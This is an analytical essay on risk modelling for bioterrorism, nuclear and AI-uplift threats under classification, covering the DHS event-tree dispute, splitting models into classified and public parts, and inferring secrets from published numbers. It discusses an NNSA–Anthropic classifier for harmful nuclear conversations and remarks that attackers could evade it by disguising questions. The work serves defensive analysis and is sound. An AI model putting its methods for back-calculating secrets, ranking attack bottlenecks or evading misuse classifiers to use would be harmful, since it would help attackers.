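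The assessment used a 17-stage event tree, a diagram in which each stage branches into possible outcomes. The committee describes the method in a chapter of its final report, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. Some stages represented the attackers' decisions, and others the chance that the authorities would stop or detect them. Each path through the tree was one scenario, and its contribution to the risk was the product of the conditional probabilities along its branches and the expected deaths. The department analysed 28 biological agents separately, and their trees contained between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios each. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion.

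For each branch, a group of experts agreed on an expected probability and apparently also gave some indication of the range. Software then drew 500 sets of probabilities and solved the tree for each set. This procedure recorded a consensus, so later users couldn't see how far the experts had disagreed. IDEA instead keeps individual answers and combines them afterwards.

Accounts of the experts differ in emphasis. Parnell and colleagues mention dozens of biological weapons experts. According to the National Academies chapter, most came from Battelle itself, although DHS planned to draw on a much wider pool. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) stresses that it elicited probabilities from intelligence analysts, who first discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making.

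### What the committee found wrong

The committee's most serious objection was that the experts had assigned fixed probabilities to the attackers' decisions, although attackers can watch what defenders do and change their plans. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts expect 70 per cent of attacks on target A, where 50 per cent succeed, and 30 per cent on target B, where 40 per cent succeed. The overall chance of success is 47 per cent. The government then protects A so well that only 10 per cent of attacks there succeed. If the attackers' choices stay the same, the overall chance falls to 19 per cent. If all the attackers switch to B, it falls only to 40 per cent, so a model with fixed choices would greatly exaggerate the value of protecting A.

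The committee wanted the model to calculate the attackers' choices from their goals and options. DHS replied that the analysts had already taken the attackers' intelligence into account. It also argued that the committee's alternative assumed attackers always know which choice does the most harm, which even the government's own models can't reliably predict. Attackers' choices depend on the harm they think they would cause, and there was little evidence about that. DHS's objection to assuming all-knowing attackers is reasonable, but an analyst's single number can't cover defences that the government hasn't yet built, and comparing possible defences is a main purpose of such a model. A cleared panel could meet both objections by estimating the attackers' choices separately for each defence under consideration.

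The committee also objected to how DHS reported the results. The department divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so the report showed each agent's share of the risk but no absolute numbers of deaths. If a new defence cut the harm from every agent by two-thirds, none of the reported results would change. The division did not make the results public, because they were classified in either form. The committee concluded that nobody could reproduce the results or check their accuracy independently.

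DHS answered that it had explained the calculation, that White House staff had asked for relative risks, and that it could easily remove the division. But readers who know the calculation still can't recover the number of deaths without the total. Absolute figures would also have let readers roughly check the model against experience, because a model that predicts many deaths a year from a rare kind of attack is probably wrong.

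One of the disputed errors shows how dividing by the total could hide a mistake. If an attacker succeeds once and then has a probability λ of succeeding at each further attempt until stopped, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ = 0.9. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25, and a correction the contractor later offered gave 91. DHS accepted that the formula was wrong but called it a typographical error. It said the mistake did not affect the results, because they were relative, and would have changed an absolute figure by a factor of two, not ten.

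The two sides also disagreed about uncertainty ranges. The committee proved that experts need only give the expected probability of each branch to calculate the average result. If a probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average result is the same as if it were 0.3. DHS wanted the ranges because they show leaders how uncertain the ranking is, and noted that the committee had called for clear communication of uncertainty. For a cleared panel, the ranges seem worth the extra work. They show where more evidence would help, and averages alone can mislead when uncertainties at different nodes are linked, as in the example of the skilled attacker.

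### A dispute about who had read what

The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) relied on briefings from August 2006 and was fairly mild. As DHS quotes it, the report found the method "adequate but incomplete". The council's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the problems.

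The committee said it made the change because it had received the full 2006 assessment only after issuing the interim report. DHS disputed this. Its security records showed that copies had gone to Parnell, to another member, Gerald Brown, and to the National Academies' headquarters in October 2006, months before the interim report came out. In spring 2007, the department explained several technical points to Parnell and Brown in conference calls, but it didn't know whether they had passed these on to the other members. It also complained that the committee had criticised a medical model proposed for 2008 rather than the one used in 2006.

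The scientists who peer-reviewed the committee's report couldn't read the classified assessment, so they relied on the committee's description of it. An outsider can check the formula for repeated attacks, but can't tell from the published documents who was right about most of the other technical points. The committee appears to have identified real weaknesses in the method, but its claim of widespread mathematical errors is harder to assess.

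DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and well supported. Its 2008 assessment added indirect economic, environmental and agricultural effects. It kept relative risks, with a revised calculation that a committee member had helped develop. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would alter the committee's judgment of the method.

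### The study of nuclear risks

At the request of the Department of Defense, the National Academies later examined how the US government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. After an unclassified first phase, a 12-member committee gathered information in classified meetings over seven months, according to their report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). A shorter 2023 edition lists the Pentagon, US Strategic Command and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory among the committee's hosts. Three members from the first phase who couldn't serve in the second helped as unpaid consultants.

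The National Academies describe the public book as the unclassified version of a classified final report. The book abridges an intermediate version marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that the government restricts without classifying. The committee could therefore examine secret methods and publish general conclusions about them, but the public can't see all the supporting evidence.

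The committee accepted that expert judgment is necessary where there is little direct experience. It recommended combining experts' opinions with models and data from similar situations, using conditional probabilities to track how events depend on each other. It found little work of this kind. Only one of the nuclear war briefings it lists, from Sandia National Laboratories and the State Department, is labelled "expert elicitation". Several others describe assessments in which officials read intelligence reports and form their own view. The list is incomplete, and the committee didn't evaluate the quality of each organisation's analysis.

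One of its observations is that, for reasons of oversight, US intelligence agencies don't analyse how adversaries interact with American plans and don't usually assess American vulnerabilities or the consequences of an attack. An intelligence analyst may therefore know an adversary's aims very well but have no professional experience of judging how that adversary would react to a new US defence. This lends some support to the earlier criticism of the bioterrorism assessment, which relied on such analysts to judge attackers' choices. A panel that has to estimate adversaries' reactions probably needs defence planners as well as intelligence analysts.

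The committee also looked at Strategic Command's assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail. Analysts there update a qualitative judgment daily for each nuclear-armed adversary. Officials briefed the president on it at least twice early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis, yet other agencies either didn't know about this work or dismissed it, and the same was true of DHS's work on nuclear terrorism. The committee thought too few people were checking or using either, and recommended that Strategic Command share its assessment more widely within the government. It also argued that experts could criticize the general method while the intelligence behind the assessment stayed secret.

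### Using AI models inside a secure facility

To estimate uplift, experts need to know what current AI systems can do, but they can't type classified questions into a public chatbot. They can try a public model on harmless questions outside the facility and bring their impressions in. To test a model on classified questions, someone has to install it on a network approved for the secrets involved, such as the top secret environment used for Anthropic's nuclear risk tests.

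More laboratories may soon have suitable computing. On 30 June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, for Restricted Data classified up to Secret. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud environment to receive "enterprise authorization" to process such data. The service will connect the agency's laboratories, production plants and other sites, and let their staff work together in real time. It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI, though the announcement does not name any AI model.

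If the agency allowed panels to use the service, members at different laboratories could read the same packet and submit estimates without travelling. They could also spread the work over several weeks, as Murray and colleagues prefer. A panel that needs Top Secret evidence would still have to meet elsewhere, and experts from other agencies would need permission to use the system. The models might also be out of date, because a developer's newest system has to pass a security review before it reaches a classified network, so a panel should record which version it used.

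Experts with access to a model on a classified network could test it on the real problem, while outside researchers have to use harmless substitutes. A weapons designer could quickly see whether the model's answers were correct, but that wouldn't show how much it helps a beginner, who might miss its errors or fail to carry out correct instructions. The panel still has to judge that, ideally with evidence from uplift studies that include beginners.

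### Small panels and shared views

Averaging several estimates works best when the experts make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and the correlation between any two is ρ, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, six experts are worth three independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, which is conceivable for colleagues who read the same reports, six are worth only 1.3, and raising the number to 20 brings the figure only to 1.4. Under these assumptions, an organiser with five people from one laboratory gains much more from a sixth person elsewhere than from another five colleagues. The heavy use of Battelle's own staff in 2006 was a weakness for this reason, however good they were individually.

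The pool of qualified people is small even for reviews. Of the five committee members who wrote the 2008 commentary on the bioterrorism assessment, Parnell and Alyson Wilson later sat on the nuclear committee, David Banks was one of its consultants and Gerald Brown reviewed its report. Their experience was valuable, but because of this overlap, similar views of risk analysis probably influenced both studies.

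Parnell and colleagues proposed that DHS appoint an independent senior panel, with experts in fields from biology to statistics and economics, to guide the analysts and review their results. They also suggested developing several types of model and comparing them. DHS had already run a simpler analysis alongside its event tree in 2006, and reported that it confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the tree's priorities. This agreement is evidence that the calculations were sound, but weaker evidence that the experts' judgments were, if both methods used the same ones. US intelligence agencies have also run a classified prediction market, which can draw on many more cleared people than a panel.

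A panel's ignorance of AI is harder to fix by adding members, because few people know both AI and weapons. Murray and colleagues ask experts to infer an AI system's broader abilities from the hardest benchmark task it can solve, which is difficult for a weapons specialist who has rarely used such a system. AI researchers without clearances can help before the classified session by explaining the benchmarks and demonstrating current models. During the session, a cleared AI specialist can correct misunderstandings about AI and leave the weapons questions to others.

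Murray and colleagues also had an AI model produce estimates, instructing it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its answers closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts in general trend and reasoning. A model on an approved network could give a cleared panel an extra set of estimates to debate. Those estimates shouldn't count as coming from five more independent experts, since one model produces them all. The model would also be estimating how useful systems like itself are to an attacker, and in a comparison on one of the cyber risk models, the AI's estimates of that usefulness were considerably lower than the human experts' estimates.

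## Splitting a model into classified and unclassified parts

A cleared panel's estimates normally stay in the secure facility, but many of the people who would use them, such as AI company managers and outside researchers, have no clearance. An organiser can get around this by splitting the risk model. The public part holds the structure (the nodes and the links between them) and the estimates for nodes that open-literature experts can judge. A cleared team estimates the secret nodes. Only interface values pass from the classified part to the public part. These are numbers, ranges or categories that stand in for the secret work behind them.

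Take the invented model from the start, in which five groups a year attempt an attack. Each has a 0.2 chance of acquiring a capability and, if it escapes detection, a 0.1 chance of carrying the attack out, and each success does 2,000 units of harm. If q is the chance of escaping detection, the expected harm per year is

5 × 0.2 × q × 0.1 × 2,000 = 200q

The public team can publish this formula and every number in it except q. If the cleared team supplies a q of 0.5, the expected harm is 100 units. Outsiders can then dispute the other numbers, or work out what happens if AI doubles the chance of acquiring the capability, without learning how detection works. They can also update the model for a new AI system without reconvening the cleared panel, unless the new system also affects detection.

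### An older division in nuclear security

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long divided its description of attackers in a similar way. The NRC says its regulations have contained "design basis threats" since 1979. These are general descriptions of the attackers that nuclear power plants and certain fuel facilities must be able to defend against, and they cover sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. NRC staff follow intelligence reports to keep the descriptions up to date, and most of their analysis is not public, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*.

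The general description of the NRC's design basis threat is public. It covers matters such as the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but the specifics are classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), a proposed revision of the rule, explains that the specifics are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which contain both classified information and safeguards information, a category for sensitive details of nuclear security. The commission also restricts its guidance on how to apply the sabotage threat.

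Safeguards information is the system's middle tier. People need a criminal history check to see it, which is much less demanding than a full clearance, so the commission can share a lot with the people who plan a plant's defences. An organiser could create a similar tier for AI company staff who need more detail than the public model gives but don't need to see the intelligence behind it.

Plant operators base each site's security plans on the threat, as the NRC (2007) described in its final revised rule. The public could comment on the proposal, but outsiders can't tell whether the secret number of attackers is high enough, and critics who think the threat should cover larger attacks have to argue without knowing that number.

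A risk modeller can't put a design basis threat directly into a chain, because it is a requirement, not a probability. Operators must defend against the described attackers with "high assurance", however likely such attackers are to appear. The general description is still worth copying, because it lets people on both sides of the secrecy barrier consider the same attacker. AI companies already use rough descriptions of this type. For example, one weapons threshold in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree.

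### From the question to the release

The public team begins by writing the question the cleared team will answer. The question has to specify the attacker, the period, the AI system (with or without its safeguards), the steps the attacker has already completed and the baseline for measuring uplift. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for weapons risks, it measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A cleared team that used 2025 tools as the baseline for the same AI system would probably find less uplift, and the public risk model would then combine numbers that measure different things.

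Confusing units can cause equally bad errors. If an attacker makes five attempts a year, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Suppose the cleared team passes on this annual figure and the public team mistakes it for the chance per attempt. The public team would then multiply it by five and expect about two successes a year, when the correct figure is 0.5. The two teams can catch such mistakes by rehearsing the whole exchange with invented numbers.

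The organiser should send the structure for classification review before anyone estimates anything, because officials can classify even work that draws only on public sources, as the Princeton student's case in Zhang and Henderson shows. Early review lets the organiser learn of any objection when only a diagram would be lost, rather than after the elicitation, when the whole study may be unusable.

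Both teams should also agree in advance on the form of each interface value, including how far to round it. Otherwise people could ask for a vague category when they dislike a result and two decimal places when they like it. The teams also need a plan for refusals. For example, they could agree that if the reviewers block any value in a group of nodes, the public model will use open estimates for the whole group, so that readers can't tell which node's value was blocked.

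Moving unclassified material into a classified system is far easier than getting anything out, so the cleared team can copy the entire public model into one. The cloud service that NNSA announced in June 2026 might be able to hold it for nuclear work up to the Secret level. The team can then calculate the final result twice, once with all its classified estimates and once with only the interface values it proposes to release. If the results differ by much, the interface leaves out something important, and the team can change it before the release.

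An authorised official then reviews the proposed values, their wording and any earlier releases on the same subject, because readers may be able to infer a secret from the numbers. If the evidence came from several agencies, each will normally have to approve the release. The review can take a long time, so the organiser should ask how long it will take before promising a publication date.

The released value needs to be accompanied by the exact question, the date, the number of experts and the version of the AI system they considered. Publishing a timetable for updates also helps, because if the cleared team revises a number only when something alarming happens, adversaries can infer from the revision that something has happened.

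### What form the value should take

Suppose the cleared team isn't sure whether attackers have learned to avoid a certain detection method. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they haven't, in which case q is 0.2, and a 30 per cent chance that they have, in which case q is 0.8. The team could pass on this belief in four ways.

| Form | What crosses | Expected harm in the public model |
|---|---|---|
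| Point value | 0.38 | 76 units |
| Range | 0.2 to 0.8 | 40 to 160 units |
| Full distribution | 70% chance of 0.2, 30% chance of 0.8 | 70% chance of 40 units, 30% chance of 160 |
| Threshold result | Probably below 0.5 | Probably below 100 units |

The point value is enough to calculate the average harm if the uncertainty about q is independent of the other nodes, but it can mislead a decision-maker. If a safeguard cost the equivalent of 100 units a year and prevented all the harm, someone who knew only the average of 76 would reject it. Someone with the full distribution would see that the safeguard is worth buying in the worse case, and that it is worth finding out which case is true. Once they knew, they would accept 40 units of harm in the better case, which has a 70% probability, and spend 100 units on the safeguard in the worse case, for an average of 58. Finding out is therefore worth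 up to 18 units a year, which could justify more intelligence work on that question.

A range shows uncertainty but not which values are more likely. The cleared team also has to state the chance that the true value lies in the range, such as 90 or 100 per cent. Ranges become less useful when several are combined. If three secret nodes each have a range of 0.2 to 0.4, multiplying the low ends gives 0.008 and multiplying the high ends gives 0.064, an eightfold spread. If these are independent 90 per cent ranges that leave 5 per cent at each end, the chance that all three true values are below their low ends is only about one in 8,000, but the public modeller can't narrow the spread without knowing how the values are distributed inside the ranges.

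A full distribution is the best form for the calculation, but it also reveals the most. The distribution in the table has two separate peaks, so a reader could guess that detection depends on a single yes-or-no fact. The cleared team could replace it with a smooth curve that has the same average and spread, but this would hide the question that was worth 18 units to answer.

Threshold results are the easiest to get through a classification review, and they suit a decision that depends on a single cut-off, but they are poor at showing change. If q rises from 0.05 to 0.45 as AI improves, the result for a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, although expected harm rises from 10 units to 90. The public modeller can infer only that expected harm is at most 100 units, and cannot infer even that if the threshold is classified, like the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409.

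Anthropic's published evaluations are unclassified, but they show why such answers are hard to use in a model. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the company's threshold for replacing the rare experts who could develop new chemical or biological weapons. A modeller can't tell from that phrase whether the chance of being wrong is 5 per cent or 40 per cent.

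For Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguished tests that can rule out a dangerous ability from tests that can rule it in. On one set of long tasks, a score below 50 per cent counted towards ruling the ability out, a score above 80 per cent counted towards ruling it in, and scores in between called for more evaluation. Passing the lower threshold alone doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, only that this test can't help rule the ability out. A cleared team could use the same three categories, which would at least prevent readers from mistaking "we can't exclude it" for "yes".

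Ratings on a scale carry more information than a threshold, but they are hard to put into a chain. Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's uplift from 0 (no more help than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a rating none of them gave. There is also no reason to think that going from 2 to 3 adds as much to an attacker's chance of success as going from 3 to 4. Someone still has to convert each rating into a probability, and for a secret node that person needs to be on the classified side.

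### When one secret affects both parts

Splitting the model causes a more serious problem if a hidden fact influences nodes in both parts. Let X be the probability of a step that the cleared team estimates, and Y the probability of a step that the open experts estimate. Both depend on the fact, so from the outside both are uncertain. The covariance of X and Y measures whether they tend to be high together. It is the average of

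(X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y])

where E[X] is the average of X. Multiplying this out and taking the average gives E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which rearranges to

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

A public model that multiplies the two averages leaves out the last term. Suppose a secret fact holds with probability 0.5. If it holds, the two steps have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If it doesn't, both are 0.1. Assume also that, once the fact is settled, success at one step doesn't affect the other. The averages are then 0.35 and 0.30, and their product is 0.105. But the true probability that an attacker completes both steps is

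0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.155

The missing 0.05 is the covariance. Leaving it out makes the public model understate the risk by almost a third, even though nobody has made a bad estimate. Members of a cleared panel can make the same error if they have access to different compartments. Here, though, even a cleared team that knows everything can't prevent it by supplying a better value of X.

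Wording the open question carefully doesn't solve the problem either. The organiser could ask the open experts for the probability of the second step *given that the attacker has completed the first*. The correct answer is 0.155 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.44, because an attacker who completes the first step has probably benefited from the secret fact. Experts who don't know that the fact exists have no reason to raise their estimate from 0.30.

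The error grows when the fact affects more nodes. If a third step has a probability of 0.8 when the fact holds and 0.2 when it doesn't, the true probability of completing all three is 0.121, but multiplying the averages gives 0.0525, less than half of that. The error can also go the other way. A group with many members might be more capable but easier to detect. If the fact makes the first step more likely (0.6 instead of 0.1) and the second step less likely (0.1 instead of 0.5), the averages are still 0.35 and 0.30, but the true probability falls to 0.055, so the public model's estimate of 0.105 is almost twice the true risk.

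Estimates of uplift can be further off than estimates of total risk. In the original two-step example, if a new AI system raises the average for the open step from 0.30 to 0.40, the public model shows a 33 per cent increase in risk. If the system helps only attackers for whom the fact doesn't hold, raising their chance from 0.1 to 0.3, the true probability rises from 0.155 to 0.165, an increase of 6 per cent. If it helps only attackers for whom the fact does hold, raising their chance from 0.5 to 0.7, the true probability rises to 0.215, an increase of 39 per cent. The open experts might measure the average effect perfectly and still not know which of these two increases is right.

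The public modeller can put limits on the error. The covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each value varies around its average. In the example these are 0.25 for X and 0.2 for Y, so the covariance is between −0.05 and 0.05 and the true probability is between 0.055 and 0.155. To calculate these limits, the modeller needs the cleared team to release the standard deviation of X as well as its average. The limits are only right if the open experts are as uncertain about Y as they should be, and experts who have never heard of the secret fact may well be too confident.

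### Passing values for each scenario

The most direct fix is for the cleared team to release a separate value for each scenario, 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, along with the probability of each scenario, which is 0.5. The open experts would estimate the second step for each scenario, giving 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The public model could then calculate the correct 0.155, and anyone could revise the open estimates later.

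For this to work, the open experts have to know what scenario A is, but the fact that defines it is secret. The cleared team can sometimes describe the scenario by something public that tends to go with the fact, such as the size of the group or whether it has specialist help, much as the NRC's public rule describes attackers without the protected details. The description has to match the secret fact closely. Suppose the fact holds in 80 per cent of the cases that match the description for scenario A, and in 20 per cent of those that match the description for B. The averages for the two steps are then 0.5 and 0.42 in scenario A, and 0.2 and 0.18 in scenario B. The public model gives 0.123, which recovers only about a third of the missing 0.05, so splitting a model into scenarios can still leave most of the error in place.

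If no safe description is good enough, the cleared team can estimate the linked nodes together and release 0.155 as a single value for both steps. It can still use the open experts' knowledge. They could answer the second question under several sets of conditions, some of them irrelevant, and send all their answers into the classified system, where the cleared team would pick the ones that apply without revealing which. But with only a combined value, outsiders could no longer check or update the open step on its own, so each new AI system would mean more work for the cleared team.

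A compromise is to release a correction factor. The true 0.155 is 1.48 times the public model's 0.105, so the public team could keep its own estimates and multiply the result by 1.48. But the factor soon becomes outdated. After the AI system in the earlier example arrives, the right factor is 1.18 if the system helps the attackers for whom the fact doesn't hold, and 1.54 if it helps those for whom it does.

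To find the link, at least one member of the cleared team should read every open node and ask whether the secret evidence would change the estimate there. Comparing the two calculations inside the classified system would also reveal the problem, since one would give 0.155 and the other 0.105, but only if the team had replaced the open experts' estimates with its own in the first calculation. If it had copied them, both calculations would give the same wrong answer.

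### What passed between NNSA and Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic already work together across the secrecy barrier, though for a different purpose. Their formal partnership began in February 2024, and the Top Secret tests of Claude 3 Sonnet began two months later. Axios reports that Anthropic prepared its models for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and that the pilot programme, due to run until February 2025, also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

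Based on the tests, NNSA wrote a list of indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, in this case harmful and benign.

NNSA and Anthropic then had to check the classifier without NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic exposing its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were correct. Anthropic made changes based on NNSA's comments and repeated the process.

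In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, labelled the other 5.2 per cent benign, and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected the error. A risk modeller who copied the uncorrected figure would have put it in the wrong node, which is a good reason to release every interface value with a full sentence explaining what it means.

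The published rates also imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones, and 0.038 ÷ 0.052 is about 0.73. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were benign. The lack of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

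Even a low false alarm rate matters because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million nuclear conversations are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms. When Anthropic tried its classifier on a portion of real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons that news from the Middle East had prompted. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own staff, who didn't know it was running.

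The exchange worked because NNSA could judge whether a label was right without revealing which secret made a prompt dangerous, and Anthropic could use artificial prompts to show how the classifier behaved without handing over anyone's conversations. A cleared team and a public team could test an interface similarly, by passing invented cases back and forth until their answers agreed.

But the result was a safeguard, so it gives a risk modeller no uplift figure for any nuclear node. The classifier's detection rate could help estimate a different node, the chance that the company notices misuse. If the classifier monitored a quarter of all traffic (an invented share), it would catch about 24 per cent of harmful conversations like those in the test. Real attackers would probably evade it more often, since they can disguise their questions.

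NNSA may well have evidence that bears on the missing probabilities. In its account of the Opus 4.6 tests, Anthropic explains that the agency shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with it, to protect sensitive nuclear information. These metrics are the partnership's closest equivalent to interface values, but Anthropic doesn't publish them. Anthropic also ran no nuclear evaluations of its own on that model, so outsiders had no open estimate from the company.

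Someone on the classified side also has to keep an interface up to date, and this partnership ran into political trouble. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Relations later improved. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists an October 2026 commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, followed by an expanded agreement to supply Claude to government bodies. The company's September 2026 system card has no section on nuclear risks, but that doesn't establish whether NNSA was still testing its models. A modeller relying on NNSA for a nuclear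 node would have needed a fallback estimate in the meantime.

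## What published results can reveal

Reviewers check an interface value before it leaves the secure facility, but readers can then combine it with everything else in the public model. They can do the same with the model's final result, which is usually what the organiser most wants to publish.

### Working back to a secret

Suppose a risk model multiplies three probabilities. Two of them, 0.05 and 0.2, are public. The third, p, is secret, and the organiser leaves it blank in the published model but reports a total risk of 0.002. Any reader can then divide:

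p = 0.002 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.2

If the organiser publishes only that the total lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the same division gives a p between 0.1 and 1. No probability can exceed 1, so readers learn only that the secret step has at least a 10 per cent chance of success.

A second secret node gives some protection. Readers of the exact total would then know that the two secret probabilities multiply to 0.2, but not whether they are 0.4 and 0.5 or 0.2 and 1. Uncertainty about the public nodes also makes the division less accurate. A group planning an attack may be able to do it more accurately than the public can, because it knows its own skills.

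### Rankings, comparisons and updates

Modellers often publish a sensitivity analysis, which changes one node at a time to see how much the result changes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought sensitivity analysis was a promising check on models that nobody can test against real catastrophes, but publishing the analysis can also expose classified or hazardous information.

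When a model multiplies a chain of probabilities, making a step with probability p certain to succeed multiplies the total by 1/p. Ranking the steps by this increase therefore lists them from least to most likely. Suppose a secret step has a probability of 0.15 and the two public steps have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2. The organiser publishes that the total lies between 0.001 and 0.01 and that the secret step ranks second. The public probabilities multiply to 0.01, so the secret one must be at least 0.1, and its rank puts it below 0.2. Readers now know that it lies between 0.1 and 0.2, although the organiser published no number for it.

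Before-and-after comparisons can reveal a secret even to readers who don't know the values of the other nodes. If a new detection system cuts the total risk from 0.002 to 0.0005 and affects only one node, the other nodes cancel out, and readers can infer that the system cut the chance of escaping detection by three-quarters. Estimates of uplift can reveal secrets in the same way. If an AI system triples the total risk and the public nodes account for a factor of 1.5, the secret nodes account for the remaining factor of 2.

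Repeated updates can also make a band unsafe even if it was safe the first time. For example, p could stay at 0.2 while better AI systems raise the attacker's chances at the public steps.

| Product of the public nodes | Published band for the total | What readers can infer about p so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.17 to 0.25 |

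The organiser can avoid this by releasing a band for p once and calculating every later total from that band. The three totals would then be 0.001 to 0.01, 0.004 to 0.04 and 0.006 to 0.06, and readers would learn nothing new about p. The totals would be too wide for many decisions, but the cleared team wouldn't have to worry about each new release.

The timing of an update can also reveal information, so a published timetable helps. But the workshop participants generally agreed that modellers should also update when the evidence changes substantially. Jackson and colleagues give examples such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack campaign. An organiser could respond to public events immediately and hold changes based on secret evidence until the next scheduled date.

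### Why a list of bottlenecks can be hazardous

A ranking of bottlenecks can help an attacker even if the model contains no secrets. Suppose three publicly known steps have success probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.05, so an attacker has a 2.8 per cent chance of completing all three. The attacker has enough money to raise any one of these probabilities by 0.1. Spending it on the first step raises the overall chance to 3.15 per cent, while spending it on the last raises the chance to 8.4 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know which step is hardest could easily spend the money on the wrong one, and the ranking removes that risk.

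A ranking based on published papers poses what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. It may also do more than draw attention, because it includes the experts' judgment about which papers are right and which difficulties matter in practice, which an attacker can't simply look up.

There are still good reasons to publish such rankings. A large state programme would learn little from them, because it probably knows from its own failures where it gets stuck. Defenders can use the rankings too, and Jackson and colleagues count identifying bottlenecks among the benefits of building a model, even before anyone adds numbers to it.

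A short delay makes publication much safer if defenders can strengthen a weak point within weeks. But if the bottleneck is a natural difficulty that protects everyone, defenders may have nothing to repair, and publishing the bottleneck mainly helps people who have not yet found it.

### Harmless items that become sensitive together

Classification by compilation, which lets officials classify a set of unclassified items, addresses a similar danger. For example, one public document might list the sites that use a certain alarm, a second might report that the alarm fails in heavy rain, and a third might give the dates when one site's backup is under repair. Someone who read all three could infer where and when to attack.

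The rule is hard to apply because a reviewer usually sees one document at a time and can't know what other information readers already have. AI adds to the difficulty by making it easy to search thousands of pages for connections.

On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat conditions. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon justified the removal by arguing that AI could help adversaries piece together detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from scattered, unclassified facts. An official said the office had moved the reports to a secure site for authorised personnel.

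Critics doubt that the removal is legal. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) that the law requires the testing office to give Congress an unclassified report without handling restrictions. They asked the Pentagon to restore the archive. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) cites another law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

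Critics in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) suspect instead that the removal is part of a wider effort to reduce scrutiny. The Pentagon had cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 the year before. One critic, Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, argues that Congress will have less information when it decides how to buy weapons.

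The Pentagon's worry is plausible, since the reports describe weapons' shortcomings year by year. But foreign governments have had up to 25 years to download the reports. POGO found that the files still opened at their old addresses on 17 August, and has since published an archive of the links. Removing the links therefore inconveniences the public more than a determined adversary. Restricting future reports would give more protection but would also weaken oversight more.

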